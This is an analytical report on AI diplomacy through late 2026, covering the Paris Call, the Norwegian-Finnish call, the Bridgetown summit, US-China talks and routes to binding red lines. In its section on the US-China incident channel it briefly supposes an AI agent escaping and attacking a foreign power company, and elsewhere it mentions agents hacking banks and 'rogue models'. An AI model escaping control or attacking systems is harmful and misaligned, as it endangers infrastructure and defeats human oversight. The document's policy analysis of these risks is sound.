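Earlier international bans have restricted private companies as well as governments, so private ownership sets AI apart less than it might seem. Governments ran the nuclear weapons programmes, whereas companies build most frontier AI, but private companies also produced CFCs. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires each member to pass criminal laws that bind its companies and citizens. An AI treaty could require the same without making companies parties to it.

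The speed of AI progress is a more serious difficulty. The AI Security Institute estimates that the length of cyber tasks models can complete doubles every 4.7 months. At that rate, it would grow roughly 34-fold over the two-year mandate on autonomous weapons. A definition that diplomats agreed on in the first month could be badly out of date before any state ratified it.

Some treaties have faster procedures. Members of the Montreal Protocol can tighten the timetable for a chemical already on its list by a vote that binds all members, without ratifying a new treaty. The Chemical Weapons Convention's list changes more slowly, and its members added the Novichok nerve agents only in 2019, more than a year after Sergei Skripal was poisoned with one in England. An AI treaty could let a technical body adjust its thresholds, but a state that fears falling behind may not want other countries to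 decide how capable its models can be.

The ease of copying AI models is the hardest problem to solve through better treaty drafting. The International Atomic Energy Agency treats 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium as roughly enough for one bomb. Producing that much takes a large plant, and stealing it leaves the owner without it. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte, which fits on a drive the size of a credit card, and a thief can copy it while leaving the original in place. Governments can monitor the chips that train and run such models, but once one copy is on the internet, people can make thousands more.

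Biological weapons are the nearest parallel to AI, because germs also multiply and a small sample is easy to hide. States banned them anyway, but they never agreed on inspections, and the ban did not stop the Soviet programme.

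## What have governments agreed so far?

By early December 2026, governments had not agreed on any binding international red line for AI, and the *Global Call* had given them until the end of that month. They had certainly talked about the subject. At the UN General Assembly in September, 135 leaders raised concerns about AI, compared with three in 2017, according to HeadTopics' *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados*. The table lists the main results of AI diplomacy from July to November:

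| Text or meeting | Who backs it | What it promises or requests | Does it name a limit? | Binding? | Who checks? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN Global Dialogue, 6–7 July | UN member states took part | Regular talks | No | No | Nobody |
| Carolina Principles, 2 September | G20 ministers, including those of the US, China and Russia | Light rules for each sector, no new AI regulators | No | No | Nobody |
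| Volker Türk's appeal, 7 September | The UN human rights chief | Asks states to agree on red lines | Leaves this to states | No | Nobody |
| Norwegian-Finnish call, 21 September | 20 states and the European Commission at first, 32 and the Commission by late November | Testing, shared incident reports, perhaps a new institution | No, only thresholds for calling a meeting | No | Nobody yet |
| US–China incident channel, September | The two governments | Contact about AI incidents | No | No treaty | The two governments |
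| Paris Call, 9 November | 6 states and 10 companies at first, 17 or 18 states and 10 or 11 companies by 23 November | Common evaluations, incident alerts, ways to interrupt models | No | No | Outsiders evaluate models, but nobody polices the promises |
| Trump–Xi meeting in Shenzhen, November | Both presidents, according to a US official | Human involvement in military decisions | Yes, but only orally | No | Nobody |
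| Bridgetown summit, 23 November | The UN Secretary-General and Barbados, as hosts | Asks states for a risk management framework within a year | No | No | Independent overseers, if states create the framework |

Only the Shenzhen entry is a specific limit, and the evidence for it is one official's account of what the two presidents agreed.

### A dialogue and an appeal

The General Assembly created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance in August 2025 for yearly talks on non-military AI. Its resolution provides for a summary by the chairs rather than a treaty, so the July meeting in Geneva could not have produced a binding limit even if most countries had wanted one. But António Guterres later said that 111 of the participating countries had never taken part in any discussion of AI before, according to Noroeste's *Guterres advierte que la IA traerá un cambio histórico de poder*, a Mexican news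 report.

These newcomers make any later agreement more legitimate, but many of them worry more about missing the benefits of AI than about its most extreme risks. One idea in Geneva was for neighbouring countries to share computing power, though Berliner Zeitung's *„Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit“* describes this as only a proposal so far.

On 7 September, Volker Türk called for red lines. His call created no duties for states, but he addressed it to countries that develop AI or supply its components, a much smaller group than the UN's 193 members. An agreement among the governments of the United States, China, Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands would cover most frontier developers and most of the chip supply chain.

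### The Norwegian-Finnish call

Jonas Gahr Støre, Norway's prime minister, and Alexander Stubb, Finland's president, published a joint appeal on 21 September. Press reports differ on how many countries signed it. InfoCom's Greek report, *22 χώρες ζητούν διεθνή εποπτεία της AI υπό ανθρώπινο έλεγχο* (2026), gives the number as 22, while *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* (Karadeglija, 2026) gives 20.

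The official text, the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), has 22 signatories representing 20 states and the European Commission. Finland has two signatories, Stubb and his prime minister, Petteri Orpo, and Ursula von der Leyen signed as president of the Commission. The 20 states are Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Norway, Singapore, South Africa, Spain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates.

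France was not an original signatory, and neither were Britain, China or the United States, as Hindustan Times (2026) points out. Shortly before the Bridgetown summit, Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's technology envoy, counted 32 states and the Commission as signatories. His total doesn't show which 12 were newcomers, so France could be among them.

The signatories ask companies to adopt transparent safety protocols, including "mandatory pre-deployment testing" and evaluation by independent experts with enough access to assess the risks. They ask governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also ask UN members to "explore creating" an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when a model crosses a capability threshold.

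The request for mandatory testing is addressed to companies, but only a government can force an unwilling company to test. Crossing one of the thresholds would lead to a meeting rather than a halt. If the institution had existed in September and had used OpenAI's definition of a Critical cyber capability, states would have met after the company confirmed that Astra had reached that level. OpenAI could still have released the model while they talked. Such an institution would give governments useful early warning, but it would not enforce a red line.

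Stubb told Politico that he would personally prefer a UN body like the International Atomic Energy Agency, according to InfoCom. He left the form open to avoid losing countries that distrust the UN, and he hopes that China and the United States will eventually join. His three main worries are biological weapons made with AI's help, cyberattacks by AI agents, and the lethal use of autonomous systems. A red line could cover any of these, but the text prohibits none of them. The organisers also chose not to ask for a slowdown or pause.

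Mark Carney, Canada's prime minister, has proposed a "technology stability" board. The name recalls the Financial Stability Board, which he once chaired. That board coordinates financial rules among major economies, but its standards are not binding unless members turn them into law. An AI version could spread common rules without a treaty, although any member could decline to adopt them.

These proposals come mostly from countries that buy frontier AI rather than host its leading developers, according to Reporter.gr's *Το «Group Chat» των ισχυρών του κόσμου*, a Greek article based on a Wall Street Journal report. These countries can set conditions for what they buy, but they can't inspect a laboratory in California without help from the United States.

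### The Paris Call

France has hosted two rounds of AI diplomacy in Paris, with different groups of signatories. At the AI Action Summit in February 2025, 58 countries signed a statement in favour of open, inclusive and ethical AI, according to The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* (2025). China and India signed, but the United States and Britain did not. The text, as published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025), covers topics such as public-interest AI projects and AI's energy use, and many countries could easily accept it because it required so little of them.

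President Emmanuel Macron's second attempt began at the G7 summit in Évian in June 2026, where leaders met the heads of AI companies. Days earlier, President Trump had ordered Anthropic to block foreign nationals from its most advanced models, citing national security. Anthropic then disabled Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all users, according to The National's *G7 pitches trusted partnership to AI chiefs* (2026). At the summit, von der Leyen argued that everyone would benefit if Europeans could safely use the best models.

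The episode showed that a government with jurisdiction over a developer can act on a frontier model very quickly. It also showed a weakness in Europe's position, because European leaders want both to restrain American models and to keep access to them.

On 9 November Macron brought together about 50 politicians, company heads and researchers, in Paris and online, and some of them signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Sabah's *Ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri birleşti! Yapay zekaya karşı 3 kritik hamle* (2026), a Turkish report that cites the Canadian government, lists the original signatories:

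- States: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway.
- Companies: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia.
- Civil society: AI Safety Connect, Ifri, LawZero and SaferAI.

Five of the six states had already signed the Norwegian-Finnish call, so France was the only government the Paris Call initially added. The main new element was the companies that signed. Google, Meta, and the US and Chinese governments had not signed, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*.

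Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* also names Japan as an early endorser, but Japan may have attended the meeting without signing the declaration. dpa-AFX's *ROUNDUP/KI-Risiken* lists Japan, Britain and Sierra Leone among the countries whose leaders took part, but not among those that signed. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also took part.

By the Bridgetown summit, Macron counted 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders as signatories, while Gill counted 17 states and 10 developers. One late signature of each kind would explain both differences. A country whose president and prime minister both signed would also explain the difference between 18 heads and 17 states.

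The commitments are more detailed than those in the Norwegian-Finnish call. The Paraguayan newspaper ABC Color, summarising a communiqué from the French presidency, reports that the signatories will develop a common way to evaluate frontier models, especially for risks from cyberattacks, CBRN weapons and loss of control. They will publish non-sensitive results in a standard format and collect them in a public repository. If that works, outsiders could compare models from different companies without first working out how the companies' safety frameworks correspond.

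Developers promise to disclose known risks, give qualified outsiders access, and set up ways to interrupt their models. Governments promise confidential channels for whistleblowers and clearer rules on who pays for large-scale damage, including cross-border damage. Together, the signatories will strengthen early warnings and consider a dedicated mechanism for international cooperation.

BetaKit reports that the developers agreed to shut their systems down "when things go awry", but ABC Color's summary mentions only mechanisms for interrupting a model, which would not by themselves oblige a developer to use them. Even on BetaKit's stricter reading, the companies can presumably decide for themselves what counts as awry.

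Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) reports that the French communiqué gives no timetable and no penalties. Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor in Ottawa, told Global News that he did not object to its contents but that without regulators to follow up, "it will never work". He is right that the text does nothing to stop companies from abandoning their promises, as several did with their safety frameworks. But public evaluation results would make a broken promise easier to notice.

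### Macron's market condition

Macron wants to put commercial pressure on companies that have not signed. In a video message to the Bridgetown summit, he argued that companies should have to agree to the Paris principles to gain access to markets, dpa-AFX reported. Google and Meta could hardly ignore such a condition if the EU adopted it.

France would struggle to impose the proposal alone. The AI Act sets common rules for the EU's single market, and member states generally cannot add their own conditions for selling an AI system that complies with the Act. The proposal would therefore probably need a change in EU law, but dpa-AFX found no official EU representative on the Paris meeting's attendee list.

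Signing the principles would also be a poor test of safety, because a company could sign and change nothing. A regulator would need to require something it can check, such as a completed outside evaluation or a working procedure for interrupting the model. A condition on market access would not cover a model that a developer uses only internally.

Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, made a similar demand at Bridgetown. She wants her government to be able to switch off any AI system it buys, as a condition of purchase, and she thinks a laboratory should pay if its agent hacks a Barbadian bank. Barbados has fewer than 300,000 people, so a large developer could refuse to sell there on those terms, but refusing would be much harder if many small countries set the same condition.

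### The Bridgetown summit

In a speech in Bridgetown, Guterres asked states to develop a multilateral framework for AI risk management "within the next year", backed by "independent and credible oversight", according to Arab News' *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*. But speaking to reporters afterwards, he asked them only to begin discussions. Even if states meet the schedule in his speech, they will finish almost eleven months after the *Global Call*'s deadline.

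The framework would contain shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, basic transparency requirements and independent evaluation of advanced models. Countries would also get help implementing these. Gill has said that it would be a structure on which countries could build their own safety systems, not a treaty or a regulation. In his opening speech, Guterres asked for comparable assessments and common terminology but rejected a single model for every country, according to WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026).

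Many countries need this help. Gill cited figures showing that high-income countries have 500 incident response teams and low-income countries have six, so a government in a poor country might not know that an AI agent had attacked its systems. Guterres wants about $3 billion in initial pledges for a fund to build poorer countries' AI capacity, but the hosts' declaration names no donors.

Mediafax's Romanian report *Omenirea trebuie să păstreze controlul asupra propriei lumi* says the summit's organisers did not intend to adopt binding rules. They also left out military uses. The United States planned to send a senior diplomat, and the organisers expected Chinese experts, but Berliner Zeitung found no evidence that either government had promised to support the framework. Guterres leaves office at the end of December and says he will urge his successor to pay particular attention to controlling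 AI. Almost all of the year he has given states will fall in his successor's term.

### Washington and Beijing

The United States and China have made more progress with each other than through the UN, but they have put very little in writing. Senior officials met on 20 September and promised further talks on AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*. After Trump met Xi Jinping later that week, the US government announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. China called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" in its 26 September statement, according to The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation*.

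The two names suggest that the governments may have different subjects in mind. A dialogue about superintelligence would be about systems that nobody has built yet, while an AI dialogue could be about chips, trade or chatbots.

An incident channel is useful even without agreement on that point. If an American AI agent escaped and attacked a Chinese power company, Beijing might think the attack was deliberate, and a quick call could prevent retaliation. But the two governments would need to agree on which incidents to report, and each would have to believe the other's explanation. A channel also wouldn't prevent the escape.

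Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. Bessent afterwards described an agreement to keep humans involved in military decisions, but no written statement included it. Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin did sign a peace declaration there. According to a headline carried by HeadTopics, the declaration was symbolic and the summit produced no arms control deal.

An earlier, narrower understanding was better documented. In November 2024, after President Biden met Xi in Lima, the White House published a statement that both had affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. That statement was not a treaty either, but other governments could quote it. The Shenzhen understanding covers many more decisions, and without a text nobody can tell what "involved" means. It could mean that an officer approves each strike, or only that an officer switches on a system in the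 morning and lets it choose targets all day.

In July 2025, China's Premier Li Qiang also proposed a new institution, the World AI Cooperation Organisation, at a conference in Shanghai, which would provisionally host it. He said it would coordinate countries' rules and technical standards and help developing countries share in the technology. The proposal contained no specific red line. The emphasis on sharing fits a complaint that Eastland describes in *US secures G20 support for light-touch rules on AI, emerging tech*. In early September, a social media account linked to Chinese state television accused the United States of using safety boundaries to control AI, and criticised Anthropic for denying China its most powerful models.

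The US government objects to almost any international body with authority over AI. Trump told the General Assembly on 22 September that the United States rejected any attempt to "construct a globalist scheme" to control AI, Karadeglija reports. The next day Michael Kratsios, his science and technology adviser, said the speed of AI progress was no reason to stop development or restrict it with new structures of global governance, according to Reporter.gr. Støre, who was then trying to recruit other leaders, said he took the president to mean that only beating China mattered.

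In the same month, the administration still negotiated with China and persuaded other G20 governments to endorse a text of its own. It seems willing to accept arrangements that it can write or leave, but not to let an institution make decisions for it. American companies are less united behind this position. Sam Altman told the UN that laboratories in San Francisco should not make the most important decisions alone, and Dario Amodei proposed an international ban on using AI to develop biological weapons.

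### The G20 and the last weeks of 2026

The last big meeting before the deadline is the G20 leaders' summit on 14 and 15 December at Trump's golf resort near Miami. Ministers are leaning away from binding limits in the AI text they have prepared for it. On 2 September, they endorsed the Carolina Principles, an American proposal for governments to regulate AI sector by sector, avoid new regulatory bodies and consider the costs of delaying useful products. The leaders have not yet formally adopted the text.

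American officials described the ministers' support as unanimous. But the United States had announced it would not invite South Africa to any G20 meeting during its presidency, according to Martí Noticias' *Estados Unidos excluye a Sudáfrica del G20 y redefine prioridades globales*. South Africa signed the Norwegian-Finnish call instead.

Australia, Canada, Germany and Türkiye belong to the G20 and also signed the Norwegian-Finnish call, so within three weeks their governments had endorsed both avoiding new AI regulators and exploring a new international institution. These positions are compatible if the institution only sets standards and calls meetings, but an inspectorate with power over companies would be hard to reconcile with the Carolina Principles. At the ministers' meeting, Henna Virkkunen of the European Commission supported innovation but also warned of attacks by rogue models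 and called for close international coordination, according to InfoCom's *Συναίνεση του G20 σε αμερικανικό πλαίσιο για πιο ευέλικτους κανόνες ΤΝ* (2026).

Formal adoption is likely but not certain. The Rio Times' *G20 Heads to Miami Without a Consensus*, an article from an automated newsroom, reports that G20 foreign ministers could not agree on a joint statement in October. A failure in Miami would embarrass the White House, but it would not produce a red line either. Britain chairs the G20 in 2027, and its prime minister, Andy Burnham, plans to put AI at the front of the agenda, but the United States will still be a member and the group works by consensus.

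### Routes to a binding limit

Amodei's proposal on biological weapons is the most promising starting point for a binding limit because states have already banned the weapons. It also wouldn't require a new treaty. In 2004 the Security Council adopted Resolution 1540, which requires every state to pass laws against terrorists and other private groups acquiring nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. A similar resolution could require states to stop developers from releasing models that give substantial help with such weapons. It would bind all 193 UN members, including those that host no frontier developer yet. But no government has publicly sponsored such a resolution, and its drafters would have to define "substantial help". The United States, China, Russia, Britain and France could each veto it.

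The right two governments support the Shenzhen understanding, and it would require neither to give up a model. To become binding, it would need a written text specifying which decisions a human must make and how much time and information that person must have. Checking compliance would remain difficult because military systems are secret. A first version could cover only nuclear launch decisions, on which both countries have already stated a position.

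The institution that Støre and Stubb want would take longer to create. President Eisenhower proposed an atomic energy agency in December 1953, and the International Atomic Energy Agency was founded in July 1957, with the United States and the Soviet Union as members. At the same pace, an AI agency proposed in September 2026 would open in 2030. It would also need a second agreement on what to prohibit, just as the Non-Proliferation Treaty followed the founding of the atomic agency by more than a decade.

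The Paris Call could lead to binding duties sooner, but in national or EU law. Legislators could require the evaluations and incident reports that its signatories now promise, then ban the sale of models that fail the evaluations. The call does not define failure. The Bridgetown framework might eventually supply common tests for this, although its sponsors have ruled out making the framework itself a regulation.

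Under one binding treaty, the Council of Europe's AI convention, each member must assess whether certain uses of AI call for a moratorium or a ban because they are incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The members could all ban the same uses, but each decides for itself, and the convention does not cover national defence.
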